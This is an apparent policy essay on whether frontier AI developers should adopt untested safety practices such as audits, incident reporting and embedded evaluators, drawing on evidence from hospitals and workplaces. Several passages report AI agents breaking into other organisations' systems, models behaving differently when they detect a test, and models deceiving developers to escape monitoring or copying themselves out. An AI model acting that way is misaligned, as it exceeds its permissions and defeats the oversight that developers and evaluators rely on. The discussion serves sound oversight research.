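# Adopting plausible but untested safety practices at AI developers

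## Which safety practices are AI developers being asked to adopt, and what about them is untested?

Airlines, hospitals, banks and nuclear plants have spent decades developing safety-management practices, which are routines for finding, judging and reducing the risks of their own work. Pilots report near misses, outside accountants check a bank's books, and reactor operators write out in full why they believe a plant is safe enough to run. Governments, researchers and AI companies are now applying these practices to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There is a plausible explanation of how most of the practices prevent harm, but few have strong evidence behind them even in the industries where they began, and AI developers have used them for a few years at most. Governments and companies have to decide whether to adopt them anyway.

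From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to hire an outside auditor each year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, after the state's House of Representatives passed it by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, that similar laws in California and New York do not require these audits.

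The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out the audit procedure. The developer first writes and publishes a safety framework, a policy stating which safeguards it will apply for which dangerous model capabilities. The auditor then reads the unredacted documents, judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, lists material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls, including how much power the responsible senior staff actually have. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

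How much this will improve safety is an open question. The auditor measures the company largely against promises that the company wrote itself, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass. The act also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accountancy, but such standards barely exist for frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which argues for more auditing, calls them nascent. It warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers constantly change their models and the software around them, and the Illinois audit comes only once a year. The paper also describes four levels of assurance, of which only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two are not yet feasible. There are no data on whether auditing reduces a developer's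 serious failures, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

The audit is one of eight practices that people now urge on frontier developers:

- Incident and near-miss reporting: staff or companies report accidents, and events that almost became accidents, to a body that looks for patterns. Aviation is the usual model.
- Protected internal reporting channels: employees can raise a safety worry inside the company, anonymously if they wish, without fear of punishment.
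- Safety cases: the developer sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, as nuclear operators do for a reactor.
- Independent audits: an outside party with no stake in the company checks its conduct against a standard.
- Embedded evaluators: outside experts work inside the company for weeks or months, with access close to an employee's, much as examiners do at large banks.
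- Capability thresholds with pre-set safeguards: the company states in advance which dangerous ability in a model, such as expert help with a biological weapon, will trigger which protections.
- Structured hazard analysis: a team goes through a system part by part with a fixed method and asks how each part could contribute to an accident. Chemical engineers do this for new plants.
- Safety-culture programmes: managers use training, surveys and their own example to get staff to put safety ahead of the schedule. The nuclear industry took up the idea after the Chernobyl accident.

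Incidents in 2026 made the choice more pressing. Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI (programs that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions that followed, including one about an intrusion into an Australian government website. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet ruled on the allegation. The harm so far has been limited. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note from early November, found no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion in the incidents that developers had disclosed.

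### Three unknowns that people run together

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful outside testing needs embedded evaluators with the access of an employee. Outside testers have usually examined a model's final version, shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. This is persuasive evidence that the tests came too late, but it does not show that a handful of embedded outsiders would have noticed the problem. OpenAI's own employees had that kind of access, and the intrusion happened anyway. Apollo is more guarded in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published a day later, where it grants that the practice "may not amount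 to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions.

Three things are unknown: how large the AI risk is, whether the practice works in the industry it came from, and whether it would still work at an AI developer.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which models improve quickly but evidence about their dangers comes in slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave society exposed. Decision theorists call the more severe form of this condition deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the model that links actions to outcomes. Car insurers don't face this problem, because they know what kinds of accident happen, roughly how often, and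 what effect seat belts have. With frontier AI, specialists disagree about whether some of the worst outcomes are even possible. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that plans based on a single forecast fail under these conditions because either the parties cannot agree on the forecast and nothing happens, or they agree and the future turns out differently.

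Only evidence from aviation or banking can show whether a practice borrowed from those industries works there. Wide use is weak evidence, because an industry can keep a practice for a century without testing it. This question is easy to overlook in the case for audits. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies "grading their own homework" have a checkered record in many industries. That is a good reason to distrust self-assessment, but it doesn't establish how much better outside auditors do. Industries with auditors also tend to have regulators, courts and insurers, which makes it hard to tell how much the audits contribute.

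Even a practice with an excellent record in other industries could fail at an AI developer. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so an evaluator may be looking at behaviour that the model shows only under evaluation. This problem has no obvious counterpart in engineering. Mengesha identifies a different obstacle for incident reporting. Nuclear operators share a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, while harms from AI often lack clear boundaries. For example, a security breach may spread into a biology laboratory, or a model may copy itself out of the company and then do nothing further. He adds that older industries built trust and common procedures over decades, and AI developers may not have that much time.

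Suppose a developer's work carries a yearly probability *p* of a disaster that costs *L*, and a safety practice removes a share *r* of that probability. Before subtracting its own cost, the practice is worth *p* × *L* × *r* a year. With invented figures of 1%, $10 billion and 5%, that is $5 million. Someone who thinks disaster is ten times likelier would value the practice at $50 million if *r* is still 5%, but if *r* is zero, the practice is worth nothing, however dangerous AI may be. The relevant *r* is the one for an AI developer, which may be far below the figure for an airline, if anyone has measured that. Evidence about incidents and capabilities bears mostly on *p* and *L*, so it does little to show whether the practice works. Under deep uncertainty people dispute all three numbers, so the formula cannot settle a decision, but it does show which number an argument is about.

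### What developers have adopted, and what the law requires

By late 2026, frontier developers had voluntarily adopted some of the eight practices and had legal duties on others. The American dates below come from Levi and colleagues and from Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules.

| Instrument | Standing in late 2026 | Practices it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Voluntary in origin; 12 companies published or updated one in 2025 | Capability thresholds |
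| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models | Published July 2025; signing is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it have applied since August 2025 | Safety frameworks, incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
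| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits start 1 January 2028 | Audits, internal reporting channels, incident reports within 72 hours |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed September 2026; voluntary and non-binding | External audits, internal oversight teams |
| Pledges on embedded evaluators | Voluntary; first teams began at Anthropic in October 2026, and OpenAI announced its pilots in November | Embedded evaluators |

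Capability thresholds have gone furthest. The count of 12 companies is from Bengio and colleagues. The best-known versions, as Mengesha describes them, are Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical risk levels, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one of these levels, its developer is supposed to add stronger safeguards. Mengesha credits the policies with firm commitments to hold a model back until the safeguards exist, though Anthropic loosened its own in a February 2026 revision. These company policies are now turning into law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws together as a de facto national standard, since developers operate both in those states and elsewhere. The penalties are small. In Illinois, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of at most $1 million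 the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company subject to the audit requirement, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

Illinois has adopted only part of aviation's approach to incident reporting, which includes near-miss schemes that collect events that end without injury. An AI developer there must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control over the model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under that wording, developers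 might never have to report agents that break into another company's computers and hurt nobody.

A large developer in Illinois must give "covered employees", whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, an internal channel for reporting dangers anonymously. It must send the person who made the report a monthly update and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any director accused in a report. Other employees, such as engineers on product teams, must rely on more general whistleblower law.

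Safety cases, hazard analysis and culture programmes are the practices with the least legal backing. The Illinois act requires developers to assess catastrophic risk but lets them choose the method, and it does not require a safety case or a culture programme. The European code goes a little further on culture, since developers of the riskiest models who sign it agree to promote a healthy risk culture among the people responsible for those risks. At the federal level, the United States has only the White House accord. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia as participants, and their pledge also includes a board committee to oversee internal and external reports. Several bills in Congress would make audits or incident reports compulsory, but none has passed. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Baker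 Botts describes as early and private. Under it, evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review each developer regularly, and federal rules would override some state rules.

Embedding outside evaluators is the newest of these practices, and the two companies that have begun doing it have set different terms. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six evaluators have desks, company equipment and most internal tools, but no access to customer data, legal correspondence or the design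 of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations and narrower terms. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, has a six-week pilot. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according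 to the terms reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Anthropic defends its arrangement by comparing it to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison weakens the company's case. He says a large bank gets whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of examined process behind them, while six people at an AI developer would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He still prefers having the six to having none, and suggests that everyone treat the arrangement as a pilot.

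## What happened when plausible safety practices were put to the test?

Researchers have measured *r*, the share of a risk that a safety practice removes, mostly in ordinary workplaces and hospitals, where injuries and infections happen often enough to be counted. Some practices cut harm substantially in controlled trials, while others that looked just as sensible made no measurable difference. For many more, nobody has run a study good enough to tell whether they work.

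### Management systems in ordinary workplaces

Much of what governments now ask of frontier developers resembles an occupational health and safety management system, which is an employer's routine for finding hazards to staff, acting on them and checking the results. In *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*, Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007) searched eight databases for evidence that such systems work. They found 23 relevant articles, of which 13 met their standard for methods and only one was of high quality. The results leaned in favour of the systems and no study found harm, but they still concluded that they could not recommend for or against the systems.

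An appraisal by the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a British body, shows why the reviewers were so cautious. Six of the 13 studies followed workplaces over time, but only one of the six had a comparison group. The only high-quality study, which was also the only randomised trial, measured whether employers had put the system in place and did not report on injuries. In other studies, many workplaces refused to take part, so the ones that agreed may have been unusually keen on safety. One study reported a 13% fall in compensation costs per employee, and two others reported insurance premiums down by 25% and 52%, but other changes at the same firms may have contributed. The Institute for Work & Health's *Workplace health and safety management systems show promise* (2007), a plain-language summary, stresses that research is lacking and that nobody has shown the systems to be ineffective.

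Eighteen years later, the evidence had not improved much. Researchers at RAND Europe screened 2,147 records for Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) and kept 53 reviews of workplace safety measures. Only two of the 53 dealt with organisational and management measures, and only three with safety culture. Most reviewers who graded the underlying studies rated them poor to moderate.

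Few of the studies counted accidents. In one review of 90 evaluations of safety training, only three measured accident or injury rates. None of 16 evaluations in the dairy industry did. Researchers more often measured what workers knew or felt about safety, but a course can raise test scores without preventing injuries. Some results are better, including one review that found moderately strong evidence that legislation reduces injuries and deaths. But the RAND team could not draw general conclusions about what works across industries, and importing a practice from another industry depends on such conclusions.

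### Infections from central lines

The best-known success in patient safety concerns central lines, the tubes that doctors place in a large vein near the heart. Bacteria can get into the blood this way, and the infection often kills. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, worked with 108 intensive care units, most of them in Michigan, to promote five procedures:

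- Wash hands.
- Use full sterile barriers while inserting the line.
- Clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine.
- Avoid the groin if possible.
- Take out any line the patient no longer needs.

Each unit appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, prepared a cart of the necessary supplies and used a checklist. Staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Infection-control specialists from outside the units' staff counted the infections and reported the numbers monthly.

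Among the 103 units that reported data, the mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. Because the mean started so far above the median, a minority of units with very high rates probably accounted for much of the drop in the mean. A statistical model that adjusted for differences between hospitals estimated a 66% reduction, which is smaller than the drop in the raw means but still large.

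The study had no control group, because every unit wanted to join the programme and choose its own starting date. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no figures from before the change, and nobody checked whether doctors followed the five procedures. Pronovost and colleagues addressed some of these concerns by reporting that the units with complete data showed a similar decline and that infection rates outside Michigan did not fall nearly as much. Shojania and Thomas (2013), in *Trends in adverse events over time*, add that doctors find these infections only when they order a blood culture, so a unit that orders fewer cultures will report fewer infections even if its patients are no safer.

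A government agency in England then tried to repeat the result with a programme called Matching Michigan, which ran in more than 200 intensive care units from 2009 to 2011. Bloodstream infection rates in adult units fell by about 60%, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, and ended at 1.48, almost the same as in Michigan. Because the units joined in stages, those in the programme could be compared with those still waiting to join, a comparison the Michigan study lacked. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that both groups improved equally fast. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell at the same rate. Something was reducing infections across English hospitals, and the programme had little detectable additional effect.

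Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units to find out why. Of the 17 that took part in Matching Michigan, one transformed its practice, five stepped up work they had already begun and 11 changed little. The procedures had been government policy since 2007. Michigan's units had met regularly and come to treat the project as their own, while many English doctors saw Matching Michigan as another order from above and suspected that officials would use the data to shame them.

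The strongest evidence for the bundle comes from a randomised trial, reported in *A multicenter, phased, cluster-randomized controlled trial to reduce central line-associated bloodstream infections* (2012). Marsteller, Sexton and colleagues assigned 35 American hospitals, with 45 intensive care units, to start in either March or October 2007. In the last quarter of that year the early starters had 1.33 infections per 1,000 line-days and the late starters 2.16. After statistical adjustment the early group's rate was 81% lower, though the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 43% to 94%. Pronovost was one of the investigators, so this was not a fully independent check. The trial and the English result are consistent if the programme helps mainly in hospitals that have not yet adopted the procedures.

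### Surgical checklists

In 2009 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist that surgical teams go through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. Hospitals around the world adopted the list quickly.

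After Ontario encouraged all its hospitals to use a surgical safety checklist, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied the results on a much larger scale in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Surgical safety checklists may not improve patient outcomes after all*. Complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%, according to HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be chance.

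The dispute since then has been over whether Ontario tested the checklist or only a mandate to use it. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of Harvard doubts the hospitals' own reports that their staff almost always used it. Urbach himself told HospiMedica that a mandate may achieve less than a scheme that hospitals develop on their own. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was also slightly below the rate that the eight hospitals reached with it, so Ontario may have had less to gain, although the mix of operations differed.

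SURPASS, a longer checklist that covers care from before the operation until after it, has better support because its evaluators also looked at hospitals that did not use it. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* reports that complications fell from 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%, while rates at the comparison hospitals did not change. The evaluators did not assign hospitals at random, so those that used SURPASS may have differed in other ways.

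### Shorter shifts for trainee doctors

Hospital trainees used to work very long shifts, and tired people make mistakes, so American rules limited how long a trainee could stay on duty and required minimum rest between shifts. But shorter shifts also mean that patients pass between doctors more often, and information can get lost at each handover. When Shojania and Thomas looked at the research in 2013, they could confidently say only that the limits did not seem to have made patients worse off.

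Two large randomised trials then tested looser rules. The FIRST trial, described in *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2016), assigned 117 surgical training programmes to either the standard rules or flexible ones without the limits on shift length and rest. Among 138,691 patients, death or serious complications occurred in 9.0% under the standard rules and 9.1% under the flexible ones. The iCOMPARE trial did the same in 63 internal medicine programmes. *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber, Bellini and colleagues, 2019) reports that the share of patients who died within 30 days went from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones.

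Both were non-inferiority trials, which test whether one option is worse than another by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin in iCOMPARE was one percentage point, and the data were compatible with flexible rules raising mortality by up to 0.93 points. That is just within the margin, but with baseline mortality of about 12%, it would mean a considerable number of deaths. Trainees in both arms also kept the 80-hour weekly cap, so neither trial shows that unlimited hours would be safe. But these two large trials found no benefit to patients from a practice with an obvious mechanism. The limits may still be worth having for the trainees' own sake.

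### Rapid-response teams

Patients on ordinary wards often show warning signs for hours before their hearts stop. Hospitals set up rapid-response teams so that any nurse who sees these signs can call intensive-care staff to the bedside. Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2005) tested these teams in the MERIT trial, reported in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*. They randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to get a team, while the other 11 carried on as before.

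Hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 calls for emergency help per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the trial's combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with a team and 5.86 without, a difference well within chance. Defenders of the teams could point out that staff often failed to call them. Only 30% of patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care had received one. Six months was also a short time for hospitals to change their habits, and 23 hospitals was a small sample for detecting a modest effect. Later studies have not settled whether the teams help, and Shojania and Thomas call the evidence mixed.

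### Random inspections in California

Of the practices in this section, workplace inspections come closest to an external audit. California's safety regulator randomly chose some firms in hazardous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

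The estimate for injuries is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 0.5% to 17.7%. Inspected firms might also become more reluctant to record minor injuries, which would make them look safer than they were. Even so, this is a real effect from a modest intervention, and the comparison is much more convincing than a simple claim that inspected firms have fewer accidents. However, the inspectors were government officials who could impose penalties, and they checked for known hazards against detailed rules. Their job was different from that of an auditor whom an AI company picks and pays, and who would be working to standards that hardly exist yet.

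### Why before-and-after studies flatter

Of these five practices, only the infection bundle and the inspections had better results than a comparison group in a randomised test. Five well-known cases are too few and too hand-picked to give a success rate for safety practices in general, but they show how much the apparent benefit of a practice depends on the design of the study.

In Marsteller's trial, infection rates in the early hospitals fell by 70% between 2006 and the last quarter of 2007. Rates in the late hospitals, which were only just starting the programme, fell by 20% over the same period. Some of that 20% may be due to the programme's first weeks, but a study of only the early hospitals would have credited the bundle with the full 70%. In MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also declined across the two groups of hospitals combined. If Hillman and colleagues had studied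 only the hospitals with teams, they might well have reported a success.

There are several reasons for this. Medicine improves anyway, as in England, where hospitals were already working hard on infections. Organisations also tend to adopt a safety practice after a bad spell, which is partly bad luck, so the next year is usually better whatever they do. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A new programme can also change how people count, as with the blood cultures. Researchers are more likely to write up a large improvement than a small one, and journals are more likely to print it. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination noted that Robson and colleagues had made no attempt to reduce this last bias, so their review's generally positive results may be a little too positive.

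### What the successes shared

The infection bundle and the inspections both aimed at specific harms that happened often. Researchers had good reason to believe the separate parts worked before anyone tested the whole, because chlorhexidine and sterile barriers reduce infection, and fixing a dangerous machine prevents injuries on that machine. Nurses could enforce the bundle by stopping a doctor, and inspectors had legal powers. The outcomes could also be counted, and in Michigan people outside the unit recorded them.

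Shojania and Thomas describe a long-running argument in medicine over whether to put effort into narrow measures like these or into broad ones, such as better safety culture and teamwork, which might reduce many kinds of harm at once but have less evidence behind them. At least one broad measure, a teamwork programme, coincided with substantially lower surgical mortality. Hospitals prepared for the programme for months and closed operating rooms so that staff could attend. Most of the practices governments want from AI developers are broad ones.

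Staff commitment does not belong on the list of shared features, because inspection worked in California even though the firms did not volunteer for it. Dixon-Woods and Urbach both blame disappointing results on imposition from above. A mandate may do better when someone from outside checks directly and worse when people report on their own compliance, though two or three cases cannot establish that.

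### What a null result shows

A trial that finds no effect has usually ruled out only a large one. Ontario's data were compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, but not with the halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study. So a hospital director can reasonably believe that the checklist saves some lives, but not that it halves deaths in a hospital system like Ontario's.

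A null result also applies only to what the researchers added to existing practice. English units were already using chlorhexidine, so Matching Michigan gives no reason to doubt that it prevents infections. The study failed to show a benefit from a national programme to promote procedures that were already policy.

When a practice fails a test, its defenders often say that staff carried it out badly. This is sometimes true, but the same explanation can be given for any failure. It also matters less to a government than to a scientist, because a legislature that requires audits or checklists will get them as ordinary organisations carry them out, including those that only tick the boxes. Ontario's result is therefore more informative for legislators than the result from eight motivated hospitals.

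Effects on rare disasters are harder to test. If a frontier developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a practice would halve it, researchers would need about 4,700 company-years in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standards. With 12 companies split evenly between the groups, that would take almost 800 years. Nobody will run that trial, so the lack of a proven effect on catastrophes is almost no evidence about whether a practice works. Any test at AI developers has to measure more frequent events, such as security breaches or agents that exceed their permissions, and researchers then have to show that fewer of those events means less danger of a catastrophe. The workplace studies that measured knowledge instead of injuries mostly did not show that more knowledge meant fewer injuries.

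### What is known about risk management at AI developers

No one has published a controlled test of any of the eight practices at a frontier developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on research published before December 2025, so it predates the first embedded evaluators and the American state laws taking effect. It describes the evidence on AI's risks as uneven, with robust data on some, such as harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Those data are about the size of the harms, not whether the practices reduce them. The report also counts 12 companies with new or updated safety frameworks, but that measures adoption rather than results, as does the one randomised trial in Robson's review.

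Better data may come from the incident reports that California has required since January 2026, but they will be hard to interpret. Shojania and Thomas discuss a study of Dutch hospitals in which the share of patients harmed by their care rose from 4.1% in 2004 to 6.2% in 2008, while attention to safety was growing. The rate of preventable harm stayed the same, and Shojania and Thomas suspect that staff were keeping better records. Similarly, if AI developers report more incidents next year, their systems may have become more dangerous, or the companies may have become better at noticing incidents.

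## How strong does the evidence for a safety practice need to be?

Doctors often have to give advice on weak evidence, and medicine has rules for doing so. Medical panels judge how likely a practice is to work separately from how firmly to recommend it. Weak evidence can justify advice that people are free to decline, but it rarely justifies a rule for everyone. By this standard, several of the eight practices are worth suggesting to frontier developers, but none has the evidence a medical panel would normally want before recommending it to all of them.

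### The 2002 argument over safety practices

An evidence hierarchy ranks types of study by how reliably they show whether a treatment works. Systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question, usually come first, followed by single randomised trials. Studies that compare treated and untreated people without random assignment rank third, followed by reports on treated patients alone and then expert opinion. Lower-ranked studies, such as the before-and-after study of infections in Michigan, rule out fewer alternative explanations.

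In July 2002 the medical journal JAMA published a debate over how far this kind of ranking should govern safety practices. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, had recently alarmed the public by reporting that medical mistakes caused more than a million injuries and nearly 100,000 deaths a year in the United States. The figures came from studies almost a decade old (Leape, Bates and Berwick, 2002), but most people had never heard them. Congress held hearings, and hospitals began asking which practices they should adopt.

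In *Safe but sound*, Shojania, Duncan and McDonald approached the question through evidence-based medicine, drawing on a report on the evidence for more than 80 safety practices. They were concerned that adopting one practice may mean giving up another, since a hospital cannot do everything. A practice that sounds like common sense can therefore do harm if it takes money and staff time from one that works. On this view, hospitals should look for evidence first, especially when a practice is expensive.

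Some practices are much easier to test than others. Researchers can run a trial of a new catheter fairly easily, but a trial of better teamwork is much harder. A hospital that adopted only what had passed a trial might therefore improve its catheters but not its teamwork.

Leape and colleagues replied that hospitals should not wait for trials before copying practices proven in industries such as aviation, partly because patients would die during the delay. If mistakes kill nearly 100,000 patients a year, five years of waiting could lead to a great many deaths. But a higher *p* or *L*, the probability and severity of a disaster, makes a practice more valuable only if it works.

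Another premise is that airlines became extremely safe through many modest changes to equipment, training and procedures, few of which anyone had tested in a controlled experiment. That is a good reply to the claim that an industry can become safe only through trials. But airlines changed so much at once that their record does not show which changes mattered, so it is little help to a hospital that can afford only three of them.

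The argument also assumes that whatever prevents errors in a cockpit will prevent them in an operating theatre, because hurried or tired people make similar slips in both places. There were equally sensible reasons to expect shorter shifts and rapid-response teams to work, but large trials found no clear benefit to patients from either. Most of those trials came after 2002, so Leape and colleagues could not have known the results, which are available to anyone making the same argument about AI developers today.

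The two sides disagreed less than the debate format suggests. Neither had much reason to worry about cheap, sensible practices. They disagreed about expensive ones, where hospitals have to decide how much to spend on a practice that is plausible but unproven.

### Parachutes

People who think some practices need no trial often cite parachutes. *Clinical Animal Behaviour* recounts a mock systematic review in which Smith and Pell found no randomised trial showing that parachutes prevent death in people who jump out of planes. They suggested that the most radical advocates of evidence-based medicine should volunteer for one. Yeh and colleagues later ran a real trial, in which 23 of the 92 people they approached agreed to jump from an aircraft parked on the ground. They found no difference in serious injuries between those with a parachute and those without.

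The second joke has a serious point. A study can miss a real benefit if its participants were never in much danger, as may have happened in the Ontario study of the surgical checklist.

Parachutes need no trial because almost everyone who falls from a high-flying plane without a parachute dies within minutes, and almost everyone with a working one survives. Medical treatments occasionally have effects nearly this large. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* (2022) discusses dostarlimab, a drug for one type of rectal cancer. In all of the first 12 patients, doctors could no longer find any sign of the tumour, and none had yet needed the usual surgery, chemotherapy or radiation. But effects in medicine are usually modest, which is why doctors run randomised trials.

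Doctors have compared many treatments to parachutes, meaning that the benefit is too obvious to need a trial. In 2018 Michael Hayes and colleagues collected such comparisons and found that most of the treatments had been tested in at least one randomised trial, but only a minority of those tested had shown a clear benefit. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (2019) identifies 396 medical reversals, which are established practices that turned out in a trial to be no better than what they had replaced or than doing less. This count is not a failure rate, because the review covers only three prestigious journals, whose editors may prefer surprising results, but doctors had once thought each of those practices good enough to use.

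Few safety practices have effects as obvious as a parachute's. Random safety inspections in California cut injuries by about a tenth, a worthwhile reduction, but a manager at a single workplace would never notice it. Frontier developers find it even harder to see whether a practice prevents a catastrophe. If the risk is 1% a year, a company with no safety practices will still avoid catastrophe in 99 years out of 100, so a clean record is very weak evidence that a developer's precautions work.

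### How GRADE rates certainty

A fixed ranking of study types places a sloppy trial above an excellent study of another kind. Guideline panels, the committees that write medical advice, needed a more flexible method, and many now use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted it in 2003. By 2015 a public list of GRADE users included more than 80 organisations (Alexander 2015, *Clinical practice and public health guidelines*, doctoral thesis).

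The panel first defines its question by population, intervention, comparison and outcome. It then rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and all other studies of whether a treatment works start at low. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that people who get a treatment tend to differ from people who don't, and that statistical adjustment may not remove the difference. If researchers followed only treated patients and compared them with patients from the past, the rating almost always drops to very low. The Michigan study had much the same weakness, because it compared hospitals with their own earlier records.

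The panel then looks for reasons to lower the rating. There are five:

- Risk of bias: the way researchers ran the studies may have pushed the results in one direction, for instance because the people who counted infections knew which wards had the new programme.
- Imprecision: there were too few patients or events to pin down the size of the effect.
- Inconsistency: studies disagree and nobody can explain why. The surgical checklist did far better in the eight-hospital study than in Ontario.
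- Indirectness: the studies covered different people, a different intervention, a different comparison or a different outcome from those in the panel's question.
- Publication bias: studies with disappointing results may never have appeared in print.

A panel can also raise the rating of a well-run non-randomised study if the effect is large or if higher doses bring larger effects. Under GRADE, the evidence for parachutes starts with a low rating because nobody has run a proper trial, but the rating then rises because the effect is enormous.

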